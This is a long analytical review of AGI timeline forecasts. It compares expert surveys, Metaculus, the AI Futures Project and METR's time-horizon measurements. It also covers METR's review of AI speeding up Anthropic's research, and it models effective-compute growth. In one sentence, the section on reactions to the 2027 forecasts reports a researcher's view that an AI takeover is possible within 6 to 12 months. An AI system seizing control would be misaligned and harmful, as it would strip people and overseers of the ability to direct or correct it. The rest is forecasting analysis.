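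Experts also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They asked, for example, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, or substantially help to. The median expert put the chance at 60 per cent. But a quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The experts answered before OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems.

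### AI Impacts and Metaculus

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a much larger survey of researchers since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

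One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The year by which respondents gave it a 50 per cent chance has moved a long way:

| Survey | Year of a 50 per cent chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. There is also a wide spread around these dates. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

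AI Impacts asked other participants when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labor. The date for a 50 per cent chance was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for full automation shouldn't be later than the date for HLMI. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps people think of specific workers, such as a nurse or a plumber, when they read "any occupation", but of an abstract machine when they read "every task".

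How a question asks about dates also matters. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two versions should agree, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that different versions of a question can produce substantially different answers.

In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass as human in a long conversation with expert judges, do well on academic and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car. That is much less than being better than people at every job, though the car requires a capable robot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and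 found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to automate its own research very soon. Its forecasts have changed a good deal during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The date moved partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizons were doubling every four months.

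In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This changed the group's minds more than anything else. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would do better using only AI researchers than employing the world's best human researchers without AI.

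The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's own median date for TED-AI was 2035.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways. Assuming that models' research judgement will keep improving at its recent rate gives July or September 2027. Extending developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date when the histories must also match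 the slower pace of May.

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since much of the evidence comes from one company's recent record. The key number is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure as high as 1.7 by November, which is a reason to doubt both the old model and the new estimate.

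Reactions from other people who follow the field closely varied more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

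Leaders of the laboratories mostly give dates between these forecasts and the surveys. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Greg Brockman, its president, told an interviewer in 2026 that AGI would come "within the next couple years" but would be uneven, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was possible within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* adds that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. A company's target for its own research is partly a plan, which the company can influence, and it also helps attract staff and investors.

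### How much do the definitions explain?

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
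| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics tests | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Unaided AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
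| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2098 |

The two AI Impacts questions best show how much wording matters, because similar groups of people answered them at the same time. Their dates are 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between any two of the other dates in the table. Quoting only one of them can make the respondents seem to expect either fast or slow progress.

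But definitions can't explain the whole range. The Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in most ways, because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, yet its experts gave a later date. Requiring the panel to agree might add a few years, but the two groups of experts probably also have different views.

The disagreement is clearer between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI covers at least as much office work as the institute's AGI, and has to beat top experts instead of the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project still gives TED-AI at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 20 per cent for the institute's easier standard by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier and didn't assume that development would continue without a slowdown.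 Even so, the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap, so readers have to judge whose view of the evidence is better.

### What researchers say about scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Critics of large language models often cite this figure as evidence that progress is about to stall.

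The question asked only whether scaling would be enough for AGI, not whether larger models would keep getting better or when AGI would arrive by other means. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since respondents in early 2025 might or might not have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which was still new.

Researchers can also doubt that scaling is enough without expecting AGI to arrive late. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20 per cent chance of producing AGI by 2036. If it isn't enough, she thinks there is an even chance that the field will find what is missing by then. Her overall forecast is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent by 2036, although she would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey.

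A later survey shows that some researchers do combine the two views. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 per cent thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4 per cent thought they were enough.

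In the same survey, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. Together, these groups make up 68 of the 103 researchers. Since 54 said that AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of them may have meant that the breakthrough had already happened. The sample is too small and informal to show what the field believes, but it does show that a researcher can think both that scaling isn't enough and that AGI is near.

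Respondents were more doubtful about superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI far beyond the best human experts in many fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent thought it would take a breakthrough. These percentages depend on the goal as well as the method. A survey on whether scaling could automate most office work, without requiring AGI, might get a different result.

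### From plateau to acceleration

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers with the support of many governments, describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at about the present rate, or it could speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report forecasts that models will keep getting better at reasoning problems, but notes that experts disagree about whether the gains will extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

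The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw an even chance that models would score 55 per cent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the test's hardest problems, which are much more advanced than the undergraduate-level ones.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the middle scenario by extending trends on existing benchmarks. It forecasts that AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn rough proofs into formally checked ones, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Such forecasts are concrete and easy to check, but they can only cover abilities that already have a test.

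Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They generally expected AI agents to improve at programming, then mathematics and eventually AI development, until the agents could develop AI on their own. Their predictions diverged about what would happen after that. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at AI development for their own use, which would make later forecasts from public evidence harder.

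The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if the models of 2030 were better and cheaper only in ordinary ways. He thought something in between was more likely, but that it was a mistake to rule out either extreme.

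Carlini's argument against confident pessimism starts from the lack of any known limit on language models. By contrast, physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers. For language models, he says, people have only predicted things the models would never do, and the models have since done many of them. Around 2021, Carlini himself thought that training on next-token prediction could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should write down in advance the simplest result that would change their mind.

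Carlini uses the history of space travel to argue against confident optimism. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon soon afterwards. Someone extending that trend in the mid-1960s would have expected bases on the moon and people on Mars. But within five years NASA's share had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini thinks AI progress could end the same way if it depends mainly on spending more each year and investors lose patience. He suspects that some obstacle will eventually stop exponential progress, but admits that he doesn't know what it is and has no evidence for it beyond the difficulty of scaling anything up by many orders of magnitude.

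Carlini's argument doesn't show that the two extremes are equally likely, and he doesn't claim that it does. It also weakens as evidence comes in. He said he would become more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody had shown, within a year or two, how to train new models on the output of current ones. Developers now do this routinely in reinforcement learning and distillation. He expected the signs of a plateau to be more models like GPT-4.5 and perhaps a shortage of money. The laboratories' loss curves are evidence against the first of these, at least in 2026.

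Whether funding will continue is harder to judge. Carlini saw no way for investment to reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars without clear benefits to society and investors. Spending has since reached that scale, although the AI100 panel found that AI wasn't yet covering its costs. Companies may be right that the benefits are coming, but the NASA example shows that a budget can look secure until the year it is cut.

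## Why do forecasters disagree, and how well have they done?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but in one careful experiment they greatly overestimated how much it would help people at work. This record gives some reason to expect faster progress than most experts do, but also to distrust test scores.

### The record

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts badly underestimated progress on the FrontierMath test. People who follow AI more closely have also guessed too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team didn't expect a substantial speed-up. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

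In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, forecasters erred in the other direction and overestimated how much AI would help. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The tools are long obsolete, so the trial is poor evidence about today's agents, but it is a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

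*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it first found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. That is a good score for such a detailed forecast, though it is self-assessed and depends on the measure. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

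Predictions of a plateau that were definite enough to test have done worse. In March 2022, Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into the limits of scaling. The word "might" makes this hard to refute, but anyone who had relied on the warning would have been badly surprised when OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later.

Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" when it came out in August 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, asked whether AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He argued that enlarging pretraining no longer worked as well as before, and that post-training would bring better products but no more large leaps. His claim about pretraining fits OpenAI's loss curve, which was nearly flat until 2026, but his prediction about post-training failed within a year or so. ARC-AGI-3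 was almost impossible for the best models in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of it in September.

A "bear case" posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 is harder to score. It predicted that language models wouldn't lead to AGI and that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. It allowed that the new approach might be only a slight change to the design of language models, so almost any route to AGI could fit the prediction. One reader who shared its doubts suggested tests that models at the time would fail, including playing unfamiliar video games against average people, finding and completing freelance jobs, and earning a degree from an online university. Models have since made great progress on unfamiliar video games.

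The debate about that post was also about how technologies advance. Its supporters pointed out that nobody invented the car by improving horses, so AGI may come from a neglected line of research. Critics replied that the first cars were only slightly better than horses, so performance can improve smoothly even when the design changes. They also cited a contest in which 21 separate improvements made a small language model 15 times as fast to train. Whether forecasters extend the trend depends on whether they expect many small gains to add up or think a key idea is still missing.

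### How METR measures a time horizon

Many short-timeline forecasts extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, which places very different tasks on one scale according to how long they take skilled people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks. Tasks in the easiest set took software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest set included research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours.

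METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance p that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take people 2.5 hours and 20 per cent of tasks that take them 40 hours. Its horizon is therefore 10 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 2.5 hours at 80 per cent. Both horizons are the time the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

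METR's 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Later versions found a doubling time of about four months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that METR's update of 20 November 2026 put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the latest rate and more than three years at the original one. Much of the disagreement about dates therefore depends on which part of the trend people extend.

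The measure also has a ceiling, because METR can't tell where a model's success would fall to 50 per cent if the model completes nearly every task in the collection. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements with much harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, the measured horizon would also be double its true value, a difference equal to 3.6 months of progress at the latest rate.

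METR also tested work that a program can't easily grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed these tests, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and most of the tasks behind the famous chart can be checked that way.

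### Minutes inside the laboratories

In November, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI had published data on how often its agents completed tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google had published similar data for a single period. From these, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

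For comparison, he used a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that rule, OpenAI's horizon should have been 33 times as long, or almost nine hours, and Google's 41 times as long, or about six hours.

Some of the gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The rest probably arises because real work is messier: instructions are vague and success is harder to define.

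If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the effects of AI without changing their direction. That factor is about five doublings, so the delay would be about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied.

OpenAI's data look much better at lower success rates. The table uses figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two rows come from fitting the formula above to those figures, assuming that every task in a group took 2.8 or 5.7 hours (the group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale).

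| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed without help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80 per cent ones are extrapolated a long way. But they suggest how both sides can be right. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changed. By October, agents were much better at long tasks but still failed for reasons that can also affect short tasks. For example, if one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

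The tasks in OpenAI's data may also have changed. Researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work of the same length, which would make the agents seem to improve more slowly than they do. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing software for running finished models.

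When mistakes are expensive to find, the 80 per cent figure is more useful than the 50 per cent one for predicting how many people AI could replace. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Naam's data are therefore good evidence that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone for a week's worth of work. They are weaker evidence that progress has slowed, since success on long tasks more than doubled in seven months.

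### When would AI research speed itself up?

Forecasters with the shortest timelines assume that better AI will do more AI research, which will produce still better AI. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, which works against this effect.

AI progress can keep accelerating by itself only if the capacity to do research grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next improvement. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the amount of research done each month. If each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it will take 75 per cent as long, and progress will keep accelerating. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow however capable the AI becomes.

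Real laboratories also need chips for experiments, so making AI twice as good doesn't double research capacity. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher has grown far more slowly than the use of AI. METR likewise thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether such an acceleration was under way. They saw internal benchmark scores, data on training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees, and they interviewed about 15 people. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses how much the estimate depends on the analysis:

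| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR considered for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes newer, unreleased models. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, so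 they have the same weakness as the time horizon.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and compute for experiments, could have contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. These points are consistent with METR's finding about training compute, but they make the 80 per cent figure look uncertain.

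Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a real drawback of publishing them. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could help it do so. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own claim, though its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

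If anything, Anthropic had been too modest in its public statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

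Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the figure staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

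Even if the employees are right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half the work of developing a model by a factor of 12 and doesn't affect the other half. The whole job then takes 54 per cent of the original time, so progress is 1.85 times as fast. If AI sped up the first half by a factor of only six, progress would still be 1.7 times as fast, and if it did that half instantly, progress would be twice as fast.

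Further acceleration would then depend on the half that AI hasn't yet sped up. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. METR found no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the review. Choosing which experiments to run is probably a large part of the remaining work, and it resembles the tasks on which models did worst in METR's November tests. Improvement on those tests would be better evidence than another doubling of the time horizon that AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

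## How would each shift change the path to 2031 and 2036?

New architectures, looping, video, small models and automated research affect AI in such different ways that they are hard to compare directly. Effective compute gives a rough common unit. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If better methods let a developer train the same model with a quarter of the computation, each training run counts as four times its actual size.

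When both factors grow steadily, effective compute grows each year by their product:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best-known estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, which would mean effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious estimate of tenfold, with a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and the rest from better algorithms.

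Growing 15-fold each year for five years would multiply effective compute by about 760,000. The table shows when each case would reach that increase, starting from the end of 2026.

| Case | Growth a year | Total gain by end of 2031 | Total gain by end of 2036 | Reaches 760,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 5 × 3 = 15 | 760,000 | 580 billion | End of 2031 |
| Compute slows after 2028 | 15, then 4.5 | 20,500 | 38 million | Spring 2034 |
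| Compute slows now | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1,800 | 3.4 million | End of 2035 |
| Compute and efficiency both slow now | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 240 | 59,000 | Spring 2039 |

If compute growth falls to 1.5x a year, roughly what flat spending would allow by 2030, progress that would have taken five years takes about nine. If efficiency growth also falls to 2x a year, the same progress takes about 12 years. The growth in the first row can't continue to 2036 with current methods, because it would require ten million times today's training compute.

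### One-off gains and faster growth

At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, an invention that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold moves the whole path forward once, by ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about 10 months. The same invention saves more time when other progress is slower: 18 months at 4.5-fold a year and 25 months at 3-fold.

A change in the growth rate has a small effect at first, but the effect compounds. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, it would be only a third higher after one year. After eight years the gain would equal that of the tenfold invention, and then exceed it.

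METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), makes the same point about its own forecasts. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so a one-month horizon was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Starting from a model with twice the horizon would shorten that by seven months, while halving the doubling time would shorten it by 2.4 years.

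### How fast does efficiency improve?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted scaling laws that allow for progress over time. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The method wrongly assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors concedes that this assumption might have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

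Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone. They counted any further gains by the best models as efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues applied a similar method to METR's time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses an estimate based on the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

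| Method | Efficiency gain a year | Range | Time for five years of progress if compute growth falls from 5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 9.0 years |
| Prices of open models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 | 8.8 years |
| METR time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | 8.6 years |
| Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 | 7.7 years |
| Overall guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 7.2 years |

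The guess in the last row is from the Epoch AI article, whose author says it might change from day to day. The faster efficiency grows, the less a slowdown in compute matters. If efficiency does grow tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year after growth in compute itself had fallen to 1.5-fold a year.

Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI notes a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that the company's largest models may still have exceeded it. Growth of 15-fold a year could therefore have come from 5-fold growth in training compute and 3-fold growth from other improvements, or from 1.5-fold and 10-fold. The two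 cases have very different implications for a future chip shortage.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes much less progress to algorithms. It finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, shared methods improved efficiency only about 1.5-fold a year. But the paper also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same ability, so one laboratory's private methods could be improving much faster than the shared ones.

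### When efficiency depends on compute

The first table lets efficiency keep growing threefold when compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that it would, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model, the growth rate of efficiency, A, settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute used for experiments, E:

d ln A / dt = (λ/β) × d ln E / dt

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, the rate would drop by three quarters on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency growth would then fall from threefold to about 1.3-fold a year, and five years of progress would take 20 years.

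If compute growth slows around 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Higher milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. The data also show hints of diminishing returns to compute, and including these in the model delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

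The dates are already outdated. If METR's November estimate of a working-week horizon is right, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. AI would reach it by mid-2027 at the latest rate, or by early 2028 at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. METR's view that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration also counts against tying progress to the size of training runs. However, the theory includes compute for experiments, which may well have kept growing. The theory implies that limiting the size of training runs would slow progress less than an equally strict limit on all research compute.

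*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects to multiplying algorithmic progress by compute, because past algorithmic advances helped mainly at large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms improve a model only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would help little until developers had built more data centres.

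Gundlach and colleagues show how this can distort the measured rates. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of transformer with increasing compute. Efficiency appears to grow 63 per cent a year when compared with the older LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A high estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore mean that developers are getting more out of the transformer, an old invention, which they can do only while compute keeps growing.

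### What each shift contributes

A new architecture usually brings a one-off gain. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA seems to have been equivalent to about doubling the training compute, or three months of progress at 15-fold growth a year. A tenfold gain would be exceptional. If a new design's advantage over the transformer increased with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would also raise the growth rate, but only while compute grew. The estimate that this advantage would increase by 63 per cent a year assumes that compute grows about fourfold a year. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would increase by only about 15 per cent a year.

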